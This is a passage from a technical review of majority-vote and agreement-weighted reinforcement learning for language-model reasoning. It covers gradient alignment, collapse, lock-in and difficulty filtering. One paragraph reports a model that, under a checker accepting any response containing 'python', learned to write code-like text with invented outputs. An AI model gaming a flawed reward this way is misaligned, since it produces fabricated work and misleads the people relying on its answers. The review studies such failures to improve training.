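| Prompts in the batch | Angle off gold, errors unrelated ($\rho_e = 0$) | Angle off gold, errors as aligned as gold ($\rho_e = 0.02$) |
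|---|---|---|
| 16 | 32° | 34° |
| 256 | 16° | 28° |
| 4,096 | 4° | 27° |

Small batches hardly distinguish the two cases. The columns separate once the batch is well above $1/\rho_g$, here 50 prompts.

Wang and colleagues reach a more pessimistic conclusion by bounding how badly a model trained on majority labels can do. One term in the bound is the fraction of prompts whose most likely answer is wrong, and adding prompts or responses does not reduce it. The two analyses are compatible because the bound covers the worst case. It holds even if the wrong labels all push training in the same direction, but it does not show that they do.

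### Majority and gold updates on five models

Wilson and colleagues stored a compressed gradient for every response. The batch update is a weighted sum of these gradients, so they could compute the update for any reward on the same responses by changing the weights in the sum. They did this for five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, before any training, on competition-style mathematics.

Even two gold updates point in different directions when they come from different prompts, so the raw cosine between updates understates how similar two rewards are. Wilson and colleagues split the prompts into halves and measured three cosines across the halves: majority against gold ($X$), gold against gold ($Y$) and majority against majority ($Z$). The ratio $X/\sqrt{YZ}$ estimates the cosine for an unlimited batch. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base it is $0.834/\sqrt{0.842 \times 0.831}$, or about 1.00.

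| Model | Gold against gold | Majority against gold | Noise-corrected cosine (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.84 | 0.83 | 1.00 (0.99–1.01) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.61 | 0.60 | 1.00 (0.97–1.04) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.82 | 1.01 (0.97–1.02) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.37 | 0.36 | 1.00 (0.92–1.07) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.44 | 0.40 | 1.01 (0.94–1.07) |

(A noisy estimate of a cosine can exceed 1, though the cosine itself can't.) The intervals are narrow for the smallest Qwen model but wide for the Llama models, where they allow for an update about 20° off.

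The error is larger in a batch of ordinary size than the corrected figure suggests. On the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the two updates were 22° apart, and nearly all of that angle was misdirection. That comparison leaves out 92 of the 256 prompts because all the responses to each one have the same gold reward. But prompts with no correct responses still produce a majority signal if some of their responses agree. Including the omitted prompts raises $R_\perp$ from 0.43 to 0.75 and the angle to about 28°.

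Based on the lengths that Wilson and colleagues report, the other component, the part of the majority update along the gold direction, grows from about 1.06 times the gold update to 1.44 times. The labels responsible for that growth pushed the model in the same direction as gold labels would, even though they were all wrong.

A likely explanation is that much of the common direction trains the model to finish its response and state an answer. At the first step, a program found no answer to extract in a third of the responses, and both rewards give those responses zero. Even a "random vote", which takes its label from one randomly chosen response, reached a corrected cosine of 0.96 on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. So a cosine near 1 is weaker evidence of good mathematical labels than it looks. A control that rewarded any extractable answer would show how much of the similarity comes from finishing and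 stating an answer.

### The same error rate with and without a shared rule

Random errors are the easiest case to analyse. If a program flips each reward with probability $\varepsilon$, a correct response gets $1-\varepsilon$ on average and an incorrect one gets $\varepsilon$, so the gap between them falls from 1 to $1-2\varepsilon$. With mean-centred advantages, the expected update is the gold update multiplied by $1-2\varepsilon$. Flipping 30% of the rewards, for example, leaves 40% of the update's length and doesn't change its direction. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives the same kind of factor for unequal error rates, $J = 1 - \text{false-positive rate} - \text{false-negative rate}$, and the learning signal vanishes when $J$ is zero.

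Wilson and colleagues compared flipping labels at random with flipping them by a rule that removes the reward from the longest correct responses and gives one to the shortest incorrect responses. The table shows the noise-corrected cosine between the resulting updates and the gold update on Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

| Rewards flipped | At random | By length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.773 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.287 |
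| 30% | 1.04 | −0.129 |

Flipping 20% of labels by the length rule turns the update 73° away from the one gold labels give, while flipping 20% at random leaves its direction intact. The figure for 30% random flips is too noisy to have a confidence interval. Errors in the majority labels resemble random flips. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the average cosine between the gradient errors of two prompts was 0.0002 to 0.0004, about what a random reward gives. The average cosine between gold gradients was 0.022 on prompts where the majority was right.

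Whole training runs show the same contrast. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and deliberately introduced errors into the program that checked the answers. Random errors slowed learning but hardly changed the final accuracy. Accuracy suffered much more when the checker also accepted any response containing a chosen word. With "Certainly", it levelled off at 64.3%, and with "python" it fell to 0.6%, against 85.6% with a correct checker. In the "python" run, the model learned to write code-like text followed by an invented output. The checker's initial error rate did not predict whether learning would slow down, level off early or collapse.

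*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies and also concludes that the structure of errors matters more than their rate, but it reports exceptions. Reversing the rewards on 40% of questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's MATH-500 score by less than four points, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where the theory predicts only slower learning. Random errors can also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed or a penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point.

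### What this leaves for an agreement weight to do

Agreement weights replace the sum of the $g_i$ with a sum of $s_i g_i$. If the errors have no common direction, they mostly cancel with or without the weights, and the weights mainly change how much each prompt contributes to the update. The weights may also reduce the error in direction that remains in a finite batch, but so does a larger batch, and when Wilson and colleagues doubled theirs to 512 prompts, majority training still appeared to do worse than gold training.

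The majority update can also improve the model on prompts whose majority answer is wrong. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 prompts had a wrong majority and a usable gold signal. The majority update over the whole batch would have raised the expected gold reward on 82% of them. On average, the other prompts in the batch contributed +0.075 to the cosine between the batch update and such a prompt's gold gradient, while the prompt's own wrong label contributed +0.007. With gold labels, the other prompts' contribution was almost the same (+0.074).

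The gold gradients of these prompts also share a direction, with an average cosine of 0.0066. That is less than a third of the value for prompts with a correct majority, but about thirty times the value for the majority errors. Since the errors have almost no common direction, the combined gradient of the mislabelled prompts still points roughly towards the gold gradient. A weight near zero would remove this shared gold component along with the errors.

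Weighting by agreement can increase the share of the update that comes from errors the model repeats across problems. Suppose a model is asked for the average speed of a car that covers equal distances at 60 and 40 km/h, and it averages the two speeds to get 50 km/h instead of the correct 48. It will probably make the same mistake consistently on every problem of this type. If nine responses in ten agree each time, a weight of $s = p$ keeps 90% of the wrong signal, but it keeps only 40% of the signal from a hard prompt where the most common answer is correct but appears in only four responses in ten.

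The advantages on a single prompt point the same way. If a wrong majority has a share $p$ of the responses and the correct answer has a share $q$, the cosine between the majority advantages and the gold advantages is

$$-\sqrt{\frac{pq}{(1-p)(1-q)}}.$$

For $p = 0.2$ and $q = 0.1$ this is −0.17, so the wrong label gives a signal almost unrelated to the gold one. For $p = 0.8$ and $q = 0.2$ it is −1, the exact opposite of the gold signal. An agreement weight removes most of the wrong label's signal in the first case but little of it in the second.

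Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether disagreement identifies the harmful labels in *When Self-Belief Misleads*. They trained on majority labels but used gold labels for 20% of the prompts, which they chose in different ways. For Qwen3-4B-Base, choosing by the distance between majority and gold advantages, which requires knowing the answers, gave an average of 35.0 on six mathematics benchmarks. Choosing at random gave 32.2, and choosing by the entropy of the answers gave 31.5, no better than using no gold labels (32.0). On the 8B model, entropy beat random choice, 36.9 to 35.5, but choosing by advantage distance reached 39.5. Correcting a label isn't the same as discounting it, but both methods depend on disagreement to identify the labels that do damage, which it did poorly in these experiments.

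### Why the optimiser absorbs a common scale

Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient, $m$, and squared gradient, $v$. It moves the parameter by an amount proportional to $m/\sqrt{v}$. If every gradient shrinks to 0.4 of its size, $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ shrink by the same factor, so the step stays the same. A constant shrinkage therefore has little effect on training, apart from any noise that comes with it.

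Adam's rescaling does not cancel differences in weight between prompts. Suppose one prompt pushes a parameter by +3 and another by −2, for a total of +1. Halving both gives +0.5, which Adam scales back up. Weights of 0.3 and 0.8 instead give +0.9 and −1.6, a total of −0.7, so the parameter moves the other way and rescaling cannot undo that. For Agent0's prompts, whose stored shares run from 0.3 to 0.8, Adam would largely cancel the average of $f(p)$ over the batch, but not the ratio between the weights of different prompts.

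Adam also takes time to absorb a change in scale, because $v$ averages over many past steps. If a live weight rises as votes become more lopsided, new gradients are larger than the past ones averaged in $v$, and the steps grow until $v$ adjusts. Adam also rescales each parameter's gradient separately, so it can change an update's direction as well as its size. Wilson and colleagues compared raw gradients, and the steps Adam makes from them may agree more or less closely than the gradients do.

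### From single updates to whole runs

Two training runs can be very similar at each step and still produce different models. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base once with gold labels and once with majority labels, using the same prompts in the same order. After 20 steps, the accuracy of single responses on MATH-500 had risen by 23.7 points with majority labels and 26.2 points with gold labels. The accuracy of a vote among 64 responses differed more, rising from 0.747 to 0.772 with majority labels and to 0.845 with gold labels. Majority training mainly taught the model to give in a single response an answer it would already have reached by voting.

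The errors of successive steps are also not quite independent. Over nine steps, the average cosine between them was 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for gold gradients, so they added up slightly faster than random errors would. The effect is small over nine steps, but we can't confidently extrapolate it to a thousand. The runs lasted only 26 steps on one model, and Wilson and colleagues did not analyse the last part, where the policy's entropy rose sharply.

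Majority labels seem to do worse in longer runs. Wang, Lu and colleagues trained three Qwen3 base models on about 17,000 competition problems for two passes. With majority labels, accuracy rose and then collapsed, and the labels had been getting less accurate before the collapse. Training stayed stable when they used the answer key to drop every wrong label. The 4B model scored 32.0 on average when trained on majority labels and 41.1 when trained on gold labels. This is the most direct evidence that wrong labels do harm, and it supports giving wrong labels a weight of zero and right ones a weight of one. Weighting by agreement only approximates this, and the approximation is worst when the model is confident in a wrong answer.

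Wrong labels that stay the same throughout training also do damage. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for three passes on 12,769 problems labelled with the model's own wrong answers. They first removed the 16% of supposedly wrong labels that turned out to be right or doubtful. Accuracy ended 8 to 10 points lower than with correct labels, and even 10% wrong labels lowered it by 1.5 points. Training on only wrong labels did no better than rewarding any response that put its answer in the requested format, which again suggests that what a model still gains from bad labels is largely better formatting.

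*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) proposes to undo such damage by estimating the two error rates from a small labelled sample. It assumes that rewards flip at random. Zhu and Kang tested a related correction with half the labels wrong and found no consistent gain over plain GRPO, even when they supplied the true error rates. The labels followed the model's own tendencies, so the errors were not random.

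The results of the short and long runs are consistent if majority errors are unrelated at first and later become shared. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority labels and saw how that process can end. On one of their datasets, accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. After that, the model wrote near-random text followed by the same final answer to almost every prompt. Such an error pushes training in the same direction on every prompt, and an agreement weight would leave it at full strength because all the responses agree. The small batches may have contributed to the collapse, since 16 prompts are too few for errors to cancel much within a step.

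### Labels from an earlier policy

Labels that the current policy can't influence would block this route to collapse, but they turn the update further from the gold direction. Wilson and colleagues took the model after 20 steps of majority training and scored its responses against the untrained model's majority answers. These old labels were almost as accurate as current ones (right on 33% of prompts, compared with 35%), but they delivered only 63% of the gold component of the update, compared with 98% for current labels. Misdirection was also higher, at 0.29 compared with 0.24. Together, these differences put the update about 25° off gold with old labels and 14° off with current ones.

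Much of the loss probably comes from prompts on which the policy has changed its answer. If the old majority answer has become rare, few or no new responses match it, so the prompt gives little or no signal. Adam can make up for a smaller overall update, but not for the signal missing from those prompts.

Training can still succeed despite this loss. When Shafayat and colleagues computed labels once from the starting model, instead of recomputing them at every step, training became stable and reached comparable accuracy. A weaker signal may therefore be more useful than a strong one if it lets training continue without collapsing.

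Agent0 is in between, because Xia and colleagues replace its labels every cycle, after at most 40 executor steps. Late in a cycle, the labels could be about as stale as those Wilson and colleagues tested, though that depends on how much the executor changes per step.

This gives ADPO's weight a possible use whether or not the label was originally right. Narrow votes are the most likely to have a different winner some steps later, and ADPO gives them less weight. If the executor has since moved from a wrong answer to the right one, the stored label penalises the improvement, and a small weight reduces that penalty. Counting the votes again, as AnchorLoop does, would be a better remedy, and it would take almost no extra compute because the executor writes new responses to each prompt anyway.

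## Which answer wins when the vote is close

An agreement weight slows training on doubtful prompts. This limits the harm from wrong labels only if the slower run produces a better final model, or if the experimenters stop it in time. Majority training can end badly in two ways. In lock-in, nearly all the policy's probability on a single prompt moves to one answer, and training no longer changes it. In collapse, the whole model loses accuracy as its agreement rises.

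### How majority training collapses

Shafayat and colleagues saw the collapse on DAPO, a set of 17,398 competition problems. Accuracy peaked at roughly 75% of the level that training with gold labels eventually reached. Then the reward jumped, the policy moved sharply away from the starting model and accuracy dropped, all at about the same step. On 12,000 easier problems, accuracy dropped only after more than two passes through the set. The reward depends on agreement alone, so a model that gives every prompt the same answer earns the maximum.

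*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows two responses from a model in this state, Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps on science questions. One correctly calculates that a solution needs 68.4 g of sucrose, and the other derives the right formula for a wheel's maximum speed, but both then give 0 as the final answer. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports sharp declines under majority voting for three Qwen models trained on the MATH problems.

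He et al. tried to prevent the collapse by adjusting the training settings. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO and varied the sampling temperature, the number of responses per prompt, the number of updates per batch and a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Training eventually degraded under nearly every setting. The model collapsed within 180 steps with 32 responses per prompt and within 220 with 16, while runs with eight or fewer lasted a full pass through the data. The drift penalty delayed collapse by about 40 steps. When they combined the most stable settings, the model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps.

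They did not vary the learning rate, the setting most like an agreement weight, but one of their comparisons comes close. Splitting each batch of 64 prompts into 64 separate updates caused collapse within 20 steps, or at most 1,280 updates. The steadiest run, with one update per batch, lasted about 1,000 updates. The similar number of updates suggests that changing the model less after each vote delays collapse but doesn't prevent it. The comparison is rough because splitting the batches also meant training the model on stale responses.

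The size of the training set mattered more. Over 600 steps, sets of 32 or 128 problems caused no collapse, while sets of 512 or more did. He et al. also picked 32 problems on which almost every initial majority answer was wrong. The model locked in on the wrong answers, yet its accuracy on two other benchmarks improved, so locking in on bad labels is not enough to cause collapse. Shafayat et al. suggest that once the model always gives the same answer to each of a few prompts, GRPO-style training has no signal left and stops. A large set keeps supplying prompts on which the model's answers still vary, and a general habit of agreeing with itself raises the reward on all of them.

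The result most favourable to agreement weights also comes from Shafayat and colleagues. They trained on only the third of DAPO with the largest majority shares, which is equivalent to giving those prompts a weight of one and the rest a weight of zero. This delayed collapse considerably, and over three passes the model became about as accurate as one trained on the whole set with gold labels. Some of the benefit may come from having fewer prompts, though the subset still contains about 5,800, far more than the 512 on which He and colleagues saw collapse.

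### Lock-in, one problem at a time

With enough votes, training almost automatically locks in the answer that leads at the start. He et al. trained on four problems separately, with 1,024 responses per vote. The most common answer to each problem started with 7% to 15% of the responses, rose to 18% to 40% after ten steps, and exceeded 98% after fifty. The leading answer never changed, though it often does in ordinary training, which uses far fewer votes.

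Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked such changes problem by problem in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. They call a problem "degraded" if at least half the responses were right early on and accuracy later fell by more than 20 percentage points. They call it "learned" if accuracy rose from under 15% to at least 50%. The table gives their results for plain majority training on MATH-500, in percent.

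| Model | Degraded problems | Learned problems | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 53.8 | 0.2 | 43.9 | 52.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13.8 | 0.6 | 77.2 | 81.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 52.9 | 89.1 |

The final accuracies reported for Llama and Qwen2.5-7B don't fit the problem counts. At most about 31% of Llama's responses and 72% of Qwen2.5-7B's could have been right at the end, based on the size of each category and the average change in it, but the reported accuracies are 52.1% and 81.0%. Perhaps these come from earlier checkpoints. Degraded problems outnumber learned ones for all three models, though by very different margins.

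On the problems where Llama's accuracy collapsed, the correct answer won about 58% of the votes early in training and almost none in the last third. Lin and colleagues found that the collapse followed a fall in the flip rate, the fraction of recent steps at which the majority answer changed. Once accuracy on a problem had fallen, it rarely recovered.

One remedy from Lin and colleagues resembles the agreement weight. It multiplies the training signal by 1 minus half the flip rate over the last five steps, so a prompt whose label changed twice in five steps gets a weight of 0.8. It applies a further factor of 0.7 if the current majority is large despite recent flips. Lin and colleagues say the weight falls as the flip rate declines, but in their formula it rises.

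Used alone, this weight raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 24.1% to 27.1% for Llama, from 42.3% to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 57.6% to 58.6% for Qwen3-4B. Each figure is an average over five runs. Most of the Qwen2.5-7B gain comes from AIME 2025, where the model solved about two more of the 30 problems. It is unclear whether the weight acted on the reward or the loss. The paper's definition applies it to the reward, where GRPO's normalisation would cancel it, but the combined objective applies it to the loss, where it would have an effect. If it acted on the loss, these results are the most direct evidence that smaller updates help when the vote is close, though the benefit is modest.

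### A race between two answers

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, calculate each answer's probability of winning when the vote is close. They analyse a multiple-choice question that the policy answers with a single token, the letter of an option. Each option has a logit, a score whose exponential is proportional to the option's probability. At every step, the policy samples a few answers, the most frequent one earns the reward, and training updates the logits.

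Suppose two options lead, with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$. The gap between their logits is $\zeta_0 = \ln(p_1/p_2)$. On average, the leader wins more votes than the runner-up, so the gap widens, and it grows faster as it gets wider. But with only eight votes per step, the runner-up often wins by chance, which narrows the gap. Once one answer is clearly ahead, chance no longer reverses the order. In one simulated example, the last change of leader in 90% of the runs came long before the typical run locked in.

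If each option has its own separate logit and the step size $\eta$ is small, the probability that the runner-up wins approaches

$$P(\text{runner-up wins}) = \Phi^{c}\!\left(\frac{\zeta_0}{\bar\sigma\sqrt{\eta}}\right).$$

Here $\Phi^{c}(x)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds $x$, and $\bar\sigma$ is a constant that measures the noise in the votes, computed from the starting probabilities and the number of votes. Options further behind never win in this limit.

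The square root comes from averaging. If the step is a quarter as large, the policy takes about four times as many steps to settle on an answer, and each step contributes a quarter as much noise. Independent noise from four times as many steps adds up to only twice as much, so the total noise is 2 × ¼, or half the original. The leading answer's average advantage over the whole process stays the same. A smaller step therefore means that the policy is trained on more votes before it settles on an answer.

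When steps are small, the runner-up has a realistic chance of winning only if the vote starts very close. With two options, eight votes per step, no division by the standard deviation and $\eta = 0.02$, the noise $\bar\sigma\sqrt{\eta}$ is about 0.07. The runner-up's chance of winning is then 0.30 if the policy starts at 50.9% against 49.1%, but about 0.002 if it starts at 55% against 45%.

Drawing more votes per step also favours the leading answer. With two options, drawing four times as many votes has about the same effect on the odds as halving the step size, but it shortens the time until one answer wins, while halving the step size lengthens it. This fits He and colleagues' finding that more responses per prompt made collapse happen earlier.

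### What a weight does to the race

The effect of agreement weights can easily be calculated from Hwang and colleagues' law, although they did not study such weights. A constant weight $s$ on a prompt changes the step from $\eta$ to $s\eta$, which multiplies the noise in the race by $\sqrt{s}$. The table shows the runner-up's chance of winning for three starting gaps.

| Runner-up's chance at full strength | With $s = 0.5$ | With $s = 0.25$ |
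|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| 0.10 | 0.035 | 0.005 |

A smaller weight favours whichever answer is already ahead, which helps if that answer is right and hurts if the runner-up is right. If both are wrong, the final answer is wrong either way. The weight has the least effect when the vote is closest, and none at an exact tie.

The gain in accuracy depends on how often each of the two answers is right. Consider prompts where the policy settles on the runner-up 30% of the time at full strength, and suppose the leader is right for 40% of them and the runner-up for 25%. At full strength, the policy settles on the right answer in 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 25, or 35.5% of cases. With $s = 0.25$ this rises to 37.8%, and as the weight approaches zero it approaches 40%, the accuracy of the initial leader. No weight can do better than that, and getting about half of the possible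 gain, as $s = 0.25$ does, takes about four times as many steps. The third premise therefore holds only in a weak form here, because a smaller update makes the leader less likely to lose by chance whether or not it is right.

These figures assume a single-token answer, a separate logit for each option, a weight that stays constant during the race and a new vote at every step. Hwang and colleagues also leave out clipping. If the weight changes with the current agreement, its value early in the race matters most, because the winner is usually settled by the time the weight has grown.

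### When the answers share parameters

The assumption of separate logits is the least realistic of these. In a language model, every option's logit depends on the same parameters, so an update meant for one option also changes the others. Suppose B and D lead and C is far behind. Training lowers C's logit because C wins no votes. If the same update also lowers B's logit but barely affects D's, B becomes less likely relative to D even when both win the same number of votes.

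Hwang and colleagues call this spillover. It shifts the starting point at which both answers are equally likely to win away from an exact tie, so the runner-up can be the favourite. A smaller step then helps the favourite, even if it is the runner-up. If spillover gives the runner-up a 0.70 chance at full strength, their law gives it about 0.77 with $s = 0.5$ and 0.85 with $s = 0.25$, as long as the spillover stays fixed.

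The test used 500 questions per model from MMLU-Pro, each with ten options. The models were instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2 (one billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (1.5 and seven billion), and they answered with a letter and no reasoning. Most runs trained a small set of added parameters on one question, rewarding answers that matched the majority, until some letter reached a probability of 0.95. For 1,792 questions, training continued for 300 steps, and the answer never changed after reaching that level.

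The race was simulated before training, using the measured strength of the coupling between the letters' logits. The table compares three forecasts of whether the leader would win: the simulation, a formula that includes spillover, and the simple law without it. Each is graded by its Brier score, the average squared error of a probability forecast. Lower is better, and always forecasting 0.5 scores 0.25.

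| Model | Simulation | Formula with spillover | Simple law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.144 | 0.146 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.139 | 0.141 | 0.269 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.116 | 0.118 | 0.172 |

The comparison covers only runs whose outcome was in doubt and in which no third letter was likely to become a contender. In these runs, the simple law was hardly better than always predicting 0.5 for one small model and worse for the other. The simulation also beat a statistical model that Hwang and colleagues fitted to the outcomes afterwards, even though the simulation used no fitted constants. So the letters do compete, and the winner is largely predictable, but not from the starting gap alone.

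This weakens the case for the weight considerably, because a weight shrinks the noise of the votes but doesn't change the spillover's effect on the race. Hwang and colleagues show that if spillover is normally distributed across questions, the simple law can still fit on average, but only with an inflated step. The outcomes implied an inflation factor of 2.25 for Qwen2.5-7B, 19 for Llama and 23 for the smaller Qwen. If these factors are accurate, a runner-up with an average chance of 0.30 falls to about 0.26 on the 7B model with $s = 0.25$, and stays at 0.30 on the two small models. The choice of runs may have made the factors up to three times too large, but correcting for that lowers the chance on the small models only to about 0.29. The weight can still matter on a single question, but across many questions its effects in favour of leaders and of runners-up largely offset each other.

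Training on many questions at once adds more spillover, because every update also moves the answers to other questions. In sets of 64 questions, the initial leader won 68% of the races, compared with 83% when the model trained on each question alone. An agreement weight would reduce how far a doubtful question moves the other answers as well as its own, and the simple law describes neither effect.

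All of this concerns single-letter answers. A model can reach the same mathematical answer through many different thousand-token chains of reasoning, and Hwang and colleagues leave that case open.

### When the label is fixed before training

Agent0 takes only one vote among the executor's responses to each question, before the executor's training stage begins. On the two-option prompt that starts at 50.9% against 49.1%, a single vote among ten responses (with ties broken at random) makes the runner-up the label 48% of the time. With a new vote at every step, the runner-up wins 30% of the time, and a weight could lower that further. ADPO's weight can't lower the 48%, because it acts only after the label has been stored.

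The weight can slow the executor's approach to the stored answer. Agent0 stops each training stage after at most 40 steps, so with a slower approach the policy has moved less far towards a wrong label when the stage ends. The smaller update therefore limits the harm, and the difference lasts because the stage has a fixed stopping point. The next stage uses new questions, so the old label is never put to a second vote. Any correction has to come from training on related questions, as in the batches that Wilson and colleagues studied.

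Storing labels doesn't guarantee stability either. Shafayat and colleagues found that it steadied training, but when He and colleagues trained on rewards they had computed only once, validation accuracy fell to zero. Their test was extreme because they also stored the responses, eight for each of 1,024 prompts, and made 1,024 updates on them without generating new ones. Agent0's executor generates new responses as it trains, so it is closer to Shafayat and colleagues' experiment.

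## What is lost when uncertain prompts count for less

An agreement weight, whatever protection it gives, reduces the training signal from prompts on which the model's answers vary. When a correct answer key is available, the model often learns most from these prompts. Without a key, how much it can still learn from them depends on how often its answers are correct, which is different from how often they agree with each other.

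### Why half-solved prompts teach most when rewards are correct

Let $q$ be a prompt's success rate, the probability that a response is correct. With gold labels, the reward is 1 with probability $q$ and 0 otherwise. The square of such a reward equals the reward itself, so its mean square is also $q$ and its variance is

$$q - q^2 = q(1-q).$$

This is 0 if the model always succeeds or always fails, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at $q = 0.5$.

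The variance also sets the speed of learning. He and colleagues' formula for one idealised update works for gold labels with $q$ in place of $p$, and for a small update it gives

$$q' - q \approx \frac{q(1-q)}{\beta}.$$

A prompt the model solves half the time improves by $0.25/\beta$, while one it solves one time in ten improves by only $0.09/\beta$. As updates get larger (smaller $\beta$), the largest gains shift to harder prompts, which have more room to improve. The gain peaks at a solve rate of $q = 0.38$ when $\beta = 1$, and at $q = 0.12$ when $\beta = 0.25$.

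Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same variance from the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the best policy and the current one. They present $q(1-q)/(2\beta^2)$ as a lower bound on this divergence, but it is an approximation. At $q = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, the divergence is 0.120, slightly below the stated bound of 0.125. The two values nearly coincide for large $\beta$, so the practical advice to prefer prompts that the model solves about half the time still holds.

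The test of the advice used Qwen2.5-3B with gold labels. The model wrote 16 responses to each prompt. A program discarded prompts whose success rate fell outside fixed limits and tried more until it had a full batch. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Success rates kept | Average |
|---|---|
| All | 26.3 |
| Above 0 and below 1 | 27.3 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 28.4 |
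| 0.2 to 0.8 | 29.8 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 30.1 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 29.9 |
| Limit on one side only (six versions) | 23.8 to 25.9 |

On the 7B model, keeping only prompts with rates from 0.3 to 0.7 raised the average from 39.6 to 41.8. The steady rise as the limits tighten from both sides is better evidence than any single row of the table, because the error on each figure may well be a point or two. On the 3B model, dropping only the prompts with no correct response lowered the average to 24.9, and dropping only those with no wrong response lowered it to 24.2, yet dropping both raised it. Neither kind gives GRPO any signal about correctness, so it is hard to see why removing just one should hurt.

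Filtering prompts once before training, using the starting model's success rates and limits of 0.2 and 0.8, gave 26.3, no better than using every prompt. Measuring success rates during training, with the same limits, gave 29.8. Yu and colleagues found the reverse for majority labels, where weights fixed before training kept working longer than weights updated during it. The difference makes sense, because a rising success rate is progress, whereas rising agreement may only mean that the model is settling on a wrong answer.

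A milder filter was already in use by then. *DAPO* (March 2025), a training recipe, drops only the prompts whose responses are all right or all wrong, and samples more prompts to replace them. Without replacements, the useful part of each batch shrinks as the model learns to answer more prompts correctly on every attempt. The filter was the last of several changes to plain GRPO, and it raised Qwen2.5-32B's score on AIME 2024 from 42% to 50%, the largest gain from any of the changes.

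Later results are more mixed. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that the filter increased computation without improving accuracy when the model wrote eight responses per prompt. It attributes this to the fact that filtering can remove a prompt's correct responses, but DAPO drops whole prompts, so the implementation may have differed. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that using a fixed number of responses loses the hard prompts. With $q = 0.05$, for example, all 16 responses are wrong 44% of the time. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (Xu and Ding, 2025) instead chooses prompts with probability proportional to $\sqrt{q(1-q)} + 0.05$, so a prompt the model never solves is still chosen about an eleventh as often as one it solves half the time.

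*MCPO* (Liao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses gold labels but argues against favouring prompts with middling success rates. It points out that most prompts in a typical run have very high or very low success rates, so GRPO, which favours even splits between right and wrong answers, gives the most weight to a small minority. The method raises the weight of prompts the model solves more than half the time, to make its success on them reliable, and the paper reports better accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks. This is the closest supervised training comes to an argument for agreement weights, since both shift influence towards prompts on which the model is already doing well.

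Part of the motivation for MCPO looks weaker than its paper suggests. The paper reports that prompts with 16 correct responses out of 16 scored only about 95% one update later, and attributes this to forgetting. But a perfect score is partly luck. If success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1, prompts with a perfect first sample would average 17/18, or 94%, on a second sample from an unchanged model. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) takes the opposite approach to MCPO and amplifies the advantage of rare correct responses to hard prompts.

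### High agreement with no correct answer

These methods all measure $q$, while an agreement weight measures $p$. The two are equal when the majority answer is right, but $q$ can be as low as 0 when it is wrong. If eight of ten responses give the same wrong answer and the other two give different wrong answers, then $p = 0.8$ and $q = 0$. Bae and colleagues' filter would discard this prompt, while Agent0's would keep it. With $s = p$, the prompt's weight would be 0.8.

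Under the formula for small updates, a correct majority label raises the success rate by $p(1-p)/\beta$ and a wrong one lowers it by $pq/\beta$, where $p$ is the probability of the majority answer and $q$ is the probability of the correct answer. At $p = 0.3$, the gain is $0.21/\beta$. The loss is $0.03/\beta$ if one response in ten is correct, and zero if none is.

When the majority label is wrong, the sample often contains no correct response for training to push down. In *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on MATH-500 with majority labels. After 40 steps, only 45% of the prompts with a wrong majority had at least one correct response in the sample.

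So a doubtful prompt can be worth training on even when its label is usually wrong, judging only by the model's success rate on that prompt. But training on a wrong label also changes the model's answers to other prompts, and it makes the correct answer rarer, so the vote is less likely to switch to that answer later.

### What the weight shrinks besides wrong labels

The clearest loss is on prompts where the most common answer is correct but few responses reach it. If three responses in ten give the correct answer and the rest are spread across different answers, the label is correct and the success rate has plenty of room to rise, yet $s = p$ keeps only 30% of the signal.

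Even a wrong label can provide useful training signal. Suppose three responses answer 12, two answer 7 and five give five other numbers, and 7 is correct. Plain GRPO gives each of the seven minority responses an advantage of −0.65, which is appropriate for the five wrong ones. Setting $s = p$ shrinks the penalty to −0.20 for all seven. This reduces the harm to the two correct responses but also removes most of the useful penalty on the five wrong ones. No positive weight can turn the penalty on the correct responses into a reward, so training does not reinforce the correct answer even though the model has already found it.

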